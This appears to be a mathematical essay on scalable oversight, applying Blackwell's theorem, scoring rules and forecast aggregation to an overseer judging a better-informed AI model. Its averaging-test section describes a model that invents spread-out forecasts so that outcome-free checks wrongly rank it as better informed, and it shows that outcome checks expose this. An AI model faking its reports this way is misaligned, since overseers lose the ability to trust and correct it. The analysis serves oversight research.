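# What a less-informed overseer can learn about a better-informed AI system

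## How to compare what two parties know

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems that are more capable or better informed than their supervisors. The problem already arises in ordinary work. A coding agent reads all the output of its commands, while the person rating its work may read only the closing summary. This overseer has to judge answers that rest on evidence she never saw. She can use those answers, her own imperfect judgement, and comparisons between several systems. How much she can learn from them depends on how her information relates to the system's.

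Statisticians have an exact theory of when one party knows more than another. It began with Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which examines when one source of data is better than another for every possible use. Paxton's survey of Blackwell's influence, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the theory's link to AI "conceptual but precise". That seems fair, because the theory defines exactly what it means to know more, while practical tests that would rank, say, the internal representations of two language models remain an open problem.

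### A model at 90% and an overseer at 70%

Suppose an AI system, the model, and its overseer each examine a program to see whether it contains a bug. The *state* is 1 if there is a bug and 0 if there isn't, and the two are equally likely before anyone looks. Each party gets a *signal*, a reading of 0 or 1. The model's signal matches the state 90% of the time whichever state holds, and the overseer's matches it 70% of the time.

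A signal in this theory is just a table of probabilities: for each state, how likely each reading is. (Statisticians call such a table an experiment.) Together with Bayes' rule, the table fixes what a reading should do to someone's beliefs. A party who starts at 50% and reads 1 on the model's signal moves to a *posterior belief* in a bug of

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9,$$

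and a reading of 0 moves that party to 0.1. The overseer's signal produces posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3. A *decision problem* is a list of actions with a payoff for each action in each state. Here the actions might be to block the program or to let it through. If both mistakes cost the same, each party does best to follow its own reading, and the model errs 10% of the time against the overseer's 30%.

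Now suppose that someone takes the model's reading and, without looking at the program again, flips it with probability 0.25. The result matches the state if the model was right and no flip occurred (0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675) or if the model was wrong and the flip corrected it (0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025). That adds up to 0.70, the overseer's accuracy exactly. Written as tables, with states as rows and readings as columns:

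$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The overseer's signal is therefore a *garbling* of the model's. In general, a signal with table $Q$ is a garbling of a signal with table $P$ when $Q=PM$ for some table $M$ of randomization probabilities that does not depend on the state. A signal can be garbled by adding noise or by merging readings. When signals have no noise, only merging matters. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) applies this special case to AI evaluation.

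Randomly flipping the overseer's 70% accurate signal cannot make it 90% accurate, because the flip probability would have to be −0.5. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture from an open course in quantitative economics, gives a more general argument based on the fact that every posterior from a garbled signal is a weighted average of posteriors from the original. The overseer's posteriors are 0.3 and 0.7, and no weighted average of them equals 0.9.

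### Blackwell's theorem

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two signals about the same state. Blackwell's theorem is that these conditions are equivalent:

1. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.
2. In every decision problem, and from every prior belief, an ideal reasoner who sees $P$ can expect at least as high a payoff as one who sees $Q$.
3. The posteriors from $P$ are a mean-preserving spread of those from $Q$: they have the same average but lie further apart.

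When they hold, $P$ stands above $Q$ in the *Blackwell order*. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had proposed comparing experiments by the losses a statistician could attain with them. Blackwell showed in 1951 that a garbling can never do better by this measure, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

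A garbling can never do better than the signal it garbles, and the proof is short. Suppose $Q=PM$, and take any decision problem and any rule for acting on $Q$. Someone who sees $P$ can pass the reading through $M$ to get a synthetic reading of $Q$, then apply the rule. In each state, this gives each action the same probability as the real $Q$ would, so the expected payoff is also the same, whatever the prior. The best use of $P$ must do at least as well. In the example, the model could match the overseer's performance by flipping a quarter of its own readings.

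The converse is harder to prove. Suppose $P$ does at least as well as $Q$ in every decision problem. The proof must show that a single garbling of $P$ imitates $Q$ in all of them, rather than a different garbling for each. Börgers (2023) shows this in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* with a two-player game. An adversary picks a loss between 0 and 1 for each pair of a reading of $Q$ and a state. An imitator picks a garbling $M$ of $P$. The adversary's score is the total expected loss under $PM$ minus the total under $Q$.

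Any such list of losses defines a decision problem, with one action for each reading of $Q$. By assumption $P$ does no worse than $Q$ in it, so for each list the imitator has a garbling that holds the adversary's score to zero or less. Because the game has an equilibrium, the imitator can choose in advance a single garbling $M_0$ that does this for every list. If $PM_0$ gave some reading a higher probability than $Q$ does in some state, the adversary could score above zero by putting a loss of 1 on that combination of state and reading and 0 everywhere else. So no entry of $PM_0$ exceeds the matching entry of $Q$. Each row adds up to 1 in both tables, so no entry can be smaller either, and $PM_0=Q$.

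The condition on posteriors explains why information can raise expected payoff. For a given action, expected payoff is a straight line in one's belief, so the payoff of the best action is the upper edge of several straight lines, which is a convex (bowl-shaped) curve. Spreading beliefs out around the same average raises the average height on such a curve or leaves it unchanged. In the running example, the model's posteriors spread out the overseer's in this way. The overseer's 0.7 becomes 0.9 with probability 0.75 and 0.1 with probability 0.25, which still averages to 0.7. Its 0.3 becomes 0.1 with probability 0.75 and 0.9 with probability 0.25, which still averages to 0.3.

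All of this assumes a single decision-maker facing a state that does not react to her. In games, where others respond to what a player knows, the ranking needs a different definition. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives one.

### Many pairs have no ranking

The Blackwell order is partial. Suppose an alarm, such as an automatic test, fires on half of the buggy programs and none of the clean ones. If it fires, the program certainly has a bug. If it stays silent, which happens three times in four, the probability of a bug falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

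If a miss and a false alarm each carry a loss of 1, the alarm is better than the overseer's signal. Bugs occur half of the time and the alarm misses half of them, so its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the overseer's signal. If a miss instead carries a loss of 2, the overseer's signal is better. It leads to a miss 15% of the time and a false alarm 15% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.45, while the alarm's is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. The overseer can't use the alarm to do better than 0.50, because when it is silent, blocking the program has the same expected loss as allowing it. She could get 0.50 without any signal by blocking every program.

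| Expected cost | No signal | 70% signal | Alarm | 90% signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 1, false alarm 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Miss 2, false alarm 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Miss 1, false alarm 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The overseer's signal beats the alarm only when a miss is between 1.5 and 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, blocking everything is best, so neither signal is useful. Though narrow, the range is enough to rule out ranking the alarm as better in every case.

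In the bottom row of the table, where a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the alarm beats the model as well. A belief of 0.9 is not high enough to justify blocking a program in this case, so the model's signal never changes the decision, while the alarm still catches half of the bugs and never sounds without one. Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that, for two states and signals with two readings, one signal ranks above another exactly when its lower posterior is at least as low and its higher posterior at least as high. The model's posteriors, 0.1 and 0.9, bracket the overseer's 0.3 and 0.7 but not the alarm's 1/3 and 1. A crude check that is occasionally conclusive therefore gives an overseer information that could not be reproduced by adding noise to the model's 90% signal, even though the model is far more accurate on average.

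When there are only two possible states, these comparisons need to vary only the ratio of the two costs. Börgers (2023) proves in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* that if one signal does at least as well as another in every two-action problem, at every cost ratio, it does at least as well in every decision problem.

With three or more states, a small change in a signal's probabilities can undo a ranking. Blackwell gives the example of a signal with two possible readings, one of which appears with probability 0, ½ and 1 in the three states. Garbling can only rescale and shift these probabilities in the same way for every state. So this signal ranks above one with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but not above one with 0.2, 0.51 and 0.8. For questions with many possible answers, it would be a coincidence if one party's measured error rates were an exact garbling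 of another's.

A single measure of informativeness can always rank two signals, but it cannot replace the order. Mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the state, is 0.216 for the alarm and 0.082 for the overseer's signal (in natural units). The alarm scores more than twice as high, yet an overseer who minds misses twice as much as false alarms should still prefer her own signal. QuantEcon compares the same alarm with its mirror image, which always fires on a bug and also fires on half of the clean programs. The two have identical mutual information, but which is better depends on how much the overseer minds each kind of error.

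### Whether the errors fall in the same places

Nothing so far depends on whether the overseer goes wrong on the same programs as the model. To say that her signal is a garbling of the model's is to say that a noisy copy of the model's reading would be as accurate as hers in each state. Her actual reading need not be any such copy. The Blackwell order uses only each party's own table, and the same two tables fit many *joint structures*, that is, many ways for the two readings to depend on each other. Here are four of them, with the belief that the model's answer deserves once someone has seen both readings:

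| Joint structure | Both right | Only model right | Only overseer right | Both wrong | Belief if they agree | Belief if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her reading is a noisy copy | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Errors independent given the state | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| She is right only where the model is | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.875 | 1 |
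| She is right wherever the model is wrong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

In every row, the model is right 90% of the time and the overseer 70%. If her reading is a noisy copy of the model's, it adds nothing once she has the model's answer. If she is right wherever the model is wrong, her reading is quite valuable, because any answer they agree on must be correct. If she is right only when the model is, the model must be correct whenever they disagree. The two agree 75%, 66%, 80% and 60% of the time across the rows. The amount paid by any scheme that rewards matching answers, a common way to elicit information when nobody can check the truth, therefore depends on how their errors overlap as well as on the two accuracies.

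Börgers distinguishes three relations that "knows more" can mean. One signal may *imply* another, so that its value determines the other's. It may make the other *redundant*, so that having both is no better than having it alone. Or it may be *more informative* in Blackwell's sense. Each relation is weaker than the one before, and only Blackwell's holds in all four rows of the running example. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (2024) makes the same point about signals that arrive in sequence, noting that if the two are independent given the state, the weaker one still adds information after the stronger one has arrived.

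A better-informed model may still miss some of what the overseer sees. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica showed in *Information Hierarchies* (2022) that for any two ranked signals, one can construct a joint structure in which the better-informed party observes the other's signal along with additional information. But the actual joint structure may differ. For larger collections of signals, such a structure may not exist. An overseer with several models and several assistants may face pairwise rankings for which no single joint structure lets every better-informed party see everything the less-informed party sees.

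A different kind of ranking holds regardless of what other information the parties have. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) find in *Comparisons of Signals* that one signal ranks above another in this sense only if each of its readings either reveals the state or determines the other party's reading. The 90% signal fails this condition under all four joint structures, because a reading of 1 leaves a 10% chance that there is no bug and does not determine the overseer's reading.

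### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose the overseer wants the model's belief and not merely its best guess. She has to reward reported probabilities in a way that makes honesty the best policy. Let $S(q,x)$ be the payment for reporting probability $q$ of a bug when the state turns out to be $x$. The rule is a *proper scoring rule* if, for every belief $p$, the expected payment

$$p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

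is as high at $q=p$ as anywhere else, and *strictly* proper if it is lower at every other report.

Simple scoring rules can fail to make honesty the best policy. If the overseer scores a reported probability $q$ as $q$ when there is a bug and $1-q$ when there is none, a model that believes 0.9 does best to report 1. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, fixes this by giving a score of $-(x-q)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if there is a bug and 0 otherwise. If the model believes the probability is $p$, its expected score is $-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$. A report therefore loses the square of its distance from the model's belief, and only the honest report is optimal. The logarithmic rule, which scores a report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

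An honest forecaster with belief $p$ expects a score of $-p(1-p)$ from the quadratic rule, which is convex in $p$. Every proper rule produces a convex curve in this way, and every convex curve comes from a proper rule. Pruss (2025), writing on a philosophy blog, uses this correspondence to restate Blackwell's order for people who care only about accurate beliefs. One signal ranks above another exactly when its expected score is at least as good under every proper rule. The expected quadratic penalty is 0.09 for the model, about 0.167 for the alarm, 0.21 for the overseer and 0.25 for someone with no signal. The logarithmic rule also puts the alarm ahead of the overseer (penalties of 0.48 and 0.61). The overseer scores better than the alarm under a rule that picks the best decision for the reported belief, counting a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and sets the penalty to the loss from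 that decision. This rule is proper, though not strictly.

Scoring rules of this kind work only if the true state is eventually revealed. Often the overseer can score the model's report only against her own reading, which is correct 70% of the time. If she applies the quadratic rule as though her reading were the truth, the model scores best by reporting the probability that her reading is 1. When the model's own reading is 1, that probability is 0.66 if the two parties' errors are independent, and 0.75 if her reading is a noisy copy of the model's.

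In the independent case she can fix this. With $y$ for her own reading, she pays

$$\frac{0.7\,S(q,y)-0.3\,S(q,1-y)}{0.4},$$

which averages out, over her errors, to exactly $S(q,x)$. The model again does best to report 0.9, and the price is only that individual payments swing more widely. *Elicitability* (2025) has a general version of this. Some kinds of noise in the data that determine a payment do no harm to incentives, and so the order that ranks data by their use in eliciting reports ranks more pairs than Blackwell's does. But the correction depends on the joint structure. Apply the same formula where her reading is a noisy copy of the model's, and the model's best report after a reading of 1 is no longer 0.9 but 1.

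### Less data, less computation, fewer concepts

"Less informed" can mean at least three things, and Blackwell's theorem describes only one of them exactly.

The overseer may have less *data*, because she read the summary while the model read the log. In this case the theorem's tables mean what they are supposed to mean, and more data would close the gap. If she could take nine independent readings of the program, each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 90.1% of the time, and her combined signal would rank above the model's single reading. With three readings, neither signal would rank above the other. The majority would be right only 78% of the time, but three readings that all point to a bug would justify a belief of 0.93 that there is one, more than the model's reading can ever justify.

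The overseer may instead have less *computation*. Suppose she and the model are both given the same very long number and asked whether its smallest prime factor ends in 7. The theorem ranks them equally because they hold identical data. It assumes an ideal reasoner, who draws every consequence of her data instantly. The same assumption gives odd results for neural networks. Each layer computes on the output of the layer before it, so it is a garbling of that layer, and QuantEcon draws the standard conclusion that successive layers can only lose information about the target. This ranks a raw medical scan above the diagnosis that a network extracts from it, though a doctor with ten minutes would rank the diagnosis higher.

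Hints show the mismatch most clearly. If the model tells the overseer one of the number's prime factors, an ideal reasoner in her position would learn nothing, because the factor already followed from her data. The hint may still help a person a great deal, because factoring is much harder than multiplying. We can still measure how often her unaided conclusions are right, say 70%, and treat that as the accuracy of her signal. The calculation works, but the table then describes her conclusions on a certain kind of question with a certain amount of time, and it can change without her getting any new evidence.

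Or she may have fewer *concepts* than the model. If the bug is a race condition (two parts of a program interfering because of their timing) and she doesn't know that programs can run in parallel, then her list of states has no entry for what the model has found. But the theorem compares signals about a shared list of states. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out the corresponding assumption in a simpler setting without noise, which is that all parties know the set of possible states and how each other's information divides it. An analyst can often relax this assumption by adding states to the list, but that helps the overseer less than it helps the analyst, who already has the concept.

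The theorem's guarantee about payoffs also requires that people update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the overseer treats her 70% accurate signal as 90% accurate, and a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Blocking is worthwhile only if her belief that there is something to block exceeds 0.8. She should therefore ignore the signal and let everything through, for an expected loss of 0.50, but she follows it and raises her expected loss to 0.75. Overreacting in this way can make a signal worse than no signal, and, as Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, the loss has no upper limit once the stakes are high enough.

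Underreacting to a signal is safer than overreacting, because it never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having no signal, but it also breaks the theorem. In an example of Whitmeyer's, an action pays 20 in state 1 and loses 30 in state 0, so it is worth taking when the probability of state 1 is above 0.6. The alternative pays nothing. The decision-maker starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway towards the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. A coarse signal should move her to 0 or 0.75. When she should move to 0.75, she reaches only 0.625, which is still enough to act on. Her expected payoff with this signal is 5. A finer signal splits the 0.75 into equally likely posteriors of 0.625 and 0.875. At 0.625 she should act, but her own belief reaches only 0.5625, so she does nothing. Her expected payoff falls to about 4.6, which is still more than the 0 she would earn with no signal.

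Whitmeyer proves that this is close to unavoidable. Among updating rules that distort Bayesian beliefs in the same way whatever the signal, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and strictly better information always helps in some problem. Human overseers are not exact Bayesians, and there is little reason to expect the weaker models that sometimes stand in for them to be. Showing such an overseer more of what the model sees can therefore make her decisions worse. The garbling relation does not depend on how she reasons. Whether the 70% signal is a noisy version of the 90% signal depends only on the two tables, and the model can match her signal's accuracy by flipping a quarter of its readings, even if she uses her own badly.

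## Two honest forecasters, one of whom knows more

Suppose an overseer has two honest probability forecasts and knows that one forecaster has all the other's information and more, but doesn't know which one. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, calculated how much accuracy she can lose by not knowing. They started from the example of a Friday in Tel Aviv when three reputable weather services put the chance of rain at 60%, 77% and 90%.

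In the model, the state is 0 or 1. Two forecasters share a prior belief, each sees a private signal, and each reports their Bayesian posterior. The overseer, here called the aggregator, sees only the two reports, $p_1$ and $p_2$. She doesn't know the prior or the signals' probabilities, and she has no record of past forecasts. She needs a rule $f(p_1,p_2)$ that combines the reports into a single forecast.

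The yardstick is an imaginary expert who knows the prior and the probabilities and sees both signals. Under squared loss (the quadratic rule), an aggregator who forecasts $q$ when the expert forecasts $p^*$ expects to lose $(q-p^*)^2$ more than the expert does. A rule's *regret* is the average of this difference in the worst case:

$$R(f)=\sup\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f(p_1,p_2)-p^*)^2\big]$$

Here sup is the largest value over all priors and joint structures the aggregator considers possible. Always forecasting ½ gives a regret of at most 1/4, so if no rule has a regret below 1/4, the reports don't help in the worst case. When one forecaster has all the other's information, $p^*$ is the better-informed forecaster's report.

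### Averaging, or following the bolder forecast

The obvious rule is to average the two forecasts. Suppose one forecaster has learned nothing and reports ½, while the other has learned the state and reports 0 or 1. The average is ¼ or ¾, which misses the right forecast by ¼ and loses 1/16, or 0.0625. This is the worst case when one forecaster has all the other's information, because averaging loses a quarter of the expected squared gap between the reports, and that expected squared gap is at most ¼. In the running example, if the overseer's reading is a noisy copy of the model's, averaging loses 0.03.

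Another rule is to follow whichever report is further from ½. An honest forecaster who reports 0 or 1 must be right, and in the running example this rule is perfect, because the model's 0.1 or 0.9 is always further from ½ than the overseer's 0.3 or 0.7. But extra evidence can also make a forecaster less certain. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which the less-informed forecaster reports 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. After a 0.2, the better-informed forecaster reports 0 with probability 5/7 and 0.7 with probability 2/7. After a 0.8, the better-informed forecaster reports 1 with probability 5/7 and 0.3 with probability 2/7. When the better-informed report is 0.7 or 0.3, the aggregator follows the less-informed one and misses by 0.5. Her expected loss is 2/7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.071, which is more than the largest possible loss from averaging. With reports of 0.19 and just under 0.81 in place of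 0.2 and 0.7, it would be about 0.09.

### The best rule, and the adversary who sets its limit

The best rule lies between these two. It takes a weighted average that favours the bolder report, but not too strongly. Define the *precision* of a report $p$ as $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at ½ and grows without limit near 0 and 1. If the reports differ by 0.4 or less, the aggregator weights them in proportion to their precision. If they differ by more, she uses the square roots of the precisions, and she adopts a report of 0 or 1 outright. Reports of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.84, and reports of 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.34. In the running example the rule loses about 0.017 on average. Its regret is

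$$\frac{5\sqrt5-11}{8}\approx 0.0225,$$

and no other rule has a lower one.

To prove this, Arieli and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses the forecasters' information in three steps:

1. The prior is ½, and the less-informed forecaster reports $x$ or $1-x$ with equal probability, where $x$ is below ½.
2. After $x$, the better-informed forecaster reports $1-x$ with probability $x/(1-x)$ and 0 otherwise. After $1-x$, the better-informed forecaster reports $x$ with the same probability and 1 otherwise.
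3. A fair coin decides which forecaster is the better-informed one.

A report of 0 or 1 gives the aggregator the answer. Her difficulty is the pair of reports $x$ and $1-x$, which appears with probability $x/(1-x)$. Each of the two is equally likely to be the better-informed one, so ½ is the best she can do even if she knows the adversary's whole plan. She then misses by $\tfrac12-x$, and her average loss is

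$$\frac{x}{1-x}\left(\tfrac12-x\right)^2.$$

A small $x$ makes the aggregator's error large but rare. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2x^2-3x+\tfrac12=0$, so the adversary's best choice is $x=(3-\sqrt5)/4\approx0.19$. The confusing reports are then 0.19 and 0.81. They appear about 24% of the time, and the aggregator is off by 0.31 when they do, so her average loss is 0.0225.

A computer search found that the precision rule's maximum loss is the same 0.0225. The search had to vary only three numbers because, against any fixed rule that treats the two forecasters alike, the adversary can do as well as possible by having the less-informed forecaster always report the same number and the better-informed forecaster report one of two others.

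### If she knows who knows more

An aggregator who knows which forecaster is better informed, and trusts that forecaster, can copy the report and lose nothing. The loss of 0.0225 comes from not knowing which forecaster that is. An overseer of an AI system usually does know, because the model read the log and she read only the summary. But she doesn't know whether the model's report is honest, and the theorem assumes that it is.

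Copying the model's forecast is optimal only if the model has all the information the overseer has. If their errors are independent given the state, her own reading should change how much she trusts the model's answer. Copying ignores this and loses about 0.006, which is still much less than the roughly 0.029 she would lose by averaging the two forecasts.

She may also be able to work out who knows more without being told. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, consider an aggregator who knows how often each forecaster reports each number. If one forecaster has all the other's information, the better-informed one's reports are more spread out in the sense of Blackwell's theorem. The aggregator can therefore follow the forecaster whose reports are more spread out and have zero regret, without ever seeing an outcome. This again depends on honest reports.

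Their main question is what happens when the state only sets the probability of the outcome. For example, a clinician might be combining an AI risk score with a specialist's judgement about a patient who belongs to either a low-risk or a high-risk group, without knowing the risk in either group. When one forecaster has all the other's information, the loss depends only on how the two reports vary together. The precision rule therefore still works when the group risks are unknown, and the regret is still 0.0225.

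### When each forecaster knows something different

Without any restriction on what the forecasters know, the regret is 1/4. Suppose each forecaster sees a separate fair coin toss, and the state is 1 exactly when the two results differ. One result alone gives no information about the state, so both forecasters honestly report 1/2. The imaginary expert sees both results and is always right, while the aggregator always receives two reports of 1/2 and can do no better than predict 1/2 herself.

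Arieli and colleagues get the same 1/4 even when the expert, like the aggregator, sees only the reports and not the signals. They make the coins very slightly biased, so that each forecaster's report reveals the toss. In one version of the set-up, matching reports mean that the state is 1, and in another they mean that it is 0. The expert knows which version applies and is always right, while the aggregator doesn't know and can hardly do better than guess.

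Aggregation can work much better when the two forecasters' signals are independent given the state. The expert can then calculate the odds for $p^*$ from the reports and the prior alone, by multiplying the odds in the two reports and dividing by the prior odds. The aggregator doesn't know the prior, which can greatly change the combined forecast. For example, if both forecasters report 8/9, each report gives odds of 8 to 1. If the prior was 0.8, both found evidence for the event, and the right combined forecast is 0.94. If the prior was 0.95, both found evidence against it, and the right forecast is 0.77.

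With two such forecasters, using the average of the reports as a guess at the prior gives a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225. Chen and colleagues have a rule with a regret of 0.0226. It adds the logarithms of the two odds and multiplies the sum by 0.5168. Not knowing the state's exact meaning does increase regret here. When the state only sets the outcome's probability, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0234, and their best rule has a regret of 0.0255.

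More forecasters should help, but they help the expert far more than the aggregator. Imagine a world where the two states are equally likely beforehand and every forecaster has an independent signal that is right 75% of the time. If the state is 1, about three quarters of the crowd report 0.75 and the rest report 0.25. In another world the prior probability of state 1 is 0.7, and the signals are such that three quarters of the crowd report 0.75 when the state is *0*. A million reports would look the same in both cases. Arieli and colleagues link many such worlds in a chain, so that nearly every crowd is ambiguous in this way. With $n$ independent forecasters whose signals have the same probabilities, they prove a regret of at least

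$$\frac14-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}.$$

This approaches 1/4 as the crowd grows, but it is below zero, and therefore useless, for crowds of fewer than about a thousand forecasters.

### Asking forecasters about one another

An aggregator can easily tell the two worlds apart if the forecasters also predict what the others will report. In the first world, they predict on average that 56% of the crowd will lean towards state 1, but 75% do. In the second, where leaning that way is common whichever state is true, they predict 88%, but only 75% do. An aggregator who picks the answer that is more popular than the crowd predicted is right in both worlds.

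This is the "surprisingly popular" rule of Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly answer "yes", and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who answer "no" probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. Weighting the votes by confidence still gives the wrong answer, because the two groups were about equally confident.

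Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best answer given the available evidence, provided that the crowd is large and its members reason ideally. They also tested it with real people on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, which gave the rule little information.

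These predictions of other people's answers are known as *second-order reports*. Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measured how much they help when there are only two forecasters. If the better-informed forecaster has seen everything that the other has, these reports reduce the aggregator's regret from 0.0225 to zero. The better-informed forecaster can predict the other's report exactly, while the less-informed forecaster's best prediction of the other's report is her own report, as the next part derives. So if the reports are 70% and 30% and both forecasters predict 30% for the other, the one who reported 70% knows more. Proper scoring rules work for both kinds of report once the outcome is known.

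| Two forecasters | Regret from reports alone | Regret with second-order reports |
|---|---|---|
| One has all the other's information | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Signals independent given the state | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 0.0014 to 0.0026 |
| No restriction | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranges run from the proven lower limit to the regret of the best known rule. The result in the bottom row is again due to the coin-toss example, in which each forecaster reports ½, predicts that the other will report ½, and would answer ½ to every further question of this type.

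Kong's identification rule is fragile because it needs an exact match between a prediction and a report. In the running example, if the model reports 0.9 and hasn't seen the overseer's noisy copy, it predicts 0.6 for her report. She reports either 0.7 or 0.3, so the two cannot match. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* describes a more robust method, which weights each forecaster by the gap between their own report and their prediction of the others' reports. The overseer's gap is zero in this example, so all the weight goes to the model. The method performs poorly when the signals are independent given the state. Kong gives its regret in that case as about 0.056, more than twenty times that of the best known rule.

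Second-order reports are less useful when the forecasters give only yes-or-no recommendations. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, found that such reports add nothing when the forecasters' information is unrestricted. With independent signals, the reports can cut the worst-case loss of accuracy from 1/2 to 1/3, but an aggregator can reach 1/4 without them by flipping a coin whenever the recommendations conflict. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, show that more elaborate, structured questions allow the best possible aggregation in a general model of independent but overlapping signals, though the hardest questions may require reasoning about as many parties as there are forecasters.

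The surprisingly popular rule is less promising for crowds of language models than for crowds of people. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated second-order information from how often different models' answers coincide over many questions, without needing the right answers. They prove that, in their setting, the correct answer's expected margin is no larger under the rule than under majority voting. They attribute this to language models sharing fewer of the biases that the rule corrects in people. Their set-up probably matters too, because shuffling the answer labels makes every label equally likely beforehand and so removes the unknown prior that caused the problem in the two worlds above. A reversed version of the rule did outperform majority voting, in theory and on standard benchmarks.

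### The averaging test

The less-informed forecaster's best prediction of the other's report is her own report because of a simple identity. Let $s$ be what the overseer has seen and $t$ the additional evidence that only the model has. The model's honest forecast is $P(x=1\mid s,t)$. Averaged over everything that $t$ might be, given what the overseer knows, it is

$$\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,P(x=1\mid s,t)=\sum_t P(x=1,t\mid s)=P(x=1\mid s),$$

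which is the overseer's own forecast. If she could predict that more evidence would raise her belief, she should have raised it already. (A sequence of forecasts with this property is a *martingale*.)

The overseer can therefore test the model without knowing any outcomes. She collects the cases in which she forecasts 70% and averages the model's forecasts on them. If the model is honest and has all her information, the average must be 70%, apart from chance variation. In one example, her reading is a noisy copy of the model's, and the model forecasts 90% in three-quarters of these cases and 10% in the rest. With forecasts this spread out, the average over a hundred cases would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points.

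An honest model can still fail. If its errors are independent of the overseer's, its forecasts average 63% on the programs she gives a 70% chance of having a bug. If she is right only where it is right, they average 74%, and if she is right wherever it is wrong, 58%. In all three cases her reading contains information that the model hasn't taken into account. She can prevent this by giving the model her reading before it answers. An honest model that uses her reading properly will then pass however its errors are related to hers, as long as 70% of those programs really have a bug. If only 60% do, a well-informed model should average 60%, and the error is hers. A failure therefore shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

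When the assumptions do hold, averages can reveal a surprising amount. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, study forecasters who are *calibrated*, meaning that events to which they give a probability of 1/3 happen a third of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a season has three equal parts. One forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain throughout the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. The other gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the other two. Each gives 2/3 in only one part, so if both are calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in the first part and two thirds in the last. The first forecaster's 1/3 is an average over the first two parts, so it can't rain at all in the middle one. Neither forecaster knew this, but someone who sees both forecasts and knows they are calibrated can deduce it without seeing the weather.

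But calibration had to be assumed, and it doesn't imply knowledge. Guo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated but of no use for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that repeats the overseer's 70% passes the averaging test.

A model can also pass while appearing much better informed than she is. Suppose it has read only the summary that she read. Whenever her forecast would be 70%, it randomly forecasts 90% with probability 0.75 and 10% with probability 0.25. Whenever hers would be 30%, it reverses these probabilities. Its forecasts average 70% and 30% on the two groups of cases, as they should, and more cases won't change that. Comparing the spread of their forecasts would wrongly identify the model as better informed. Asking for second-order reports would lead to the same mistake, because the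 model can predict her forecast perfectly. Without outcomes, she can't use these forecasts or predictions to distinguish it from an honest model that has read the whole log.

Checking outcomes soon distinguishes the two models. Among programs that the overseer gives a 70% chance of having a bug, a bug turns up in 90% of those the honest model rates at 90%, but in only 70% of those the other model rates at 90%, the same rate as without its forecast. In fifty programs rated at 90%, that means about 45 bugs if the forecasts are honest and about 35 if they are invented. The invented forecasts would also have an average quadratic penalty of 0.33, compared with 0.09 for the honest model's forecasts and 0.21 for repeating the overseer's.

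## The guarded diamond: asking a model what the overseer cannot see

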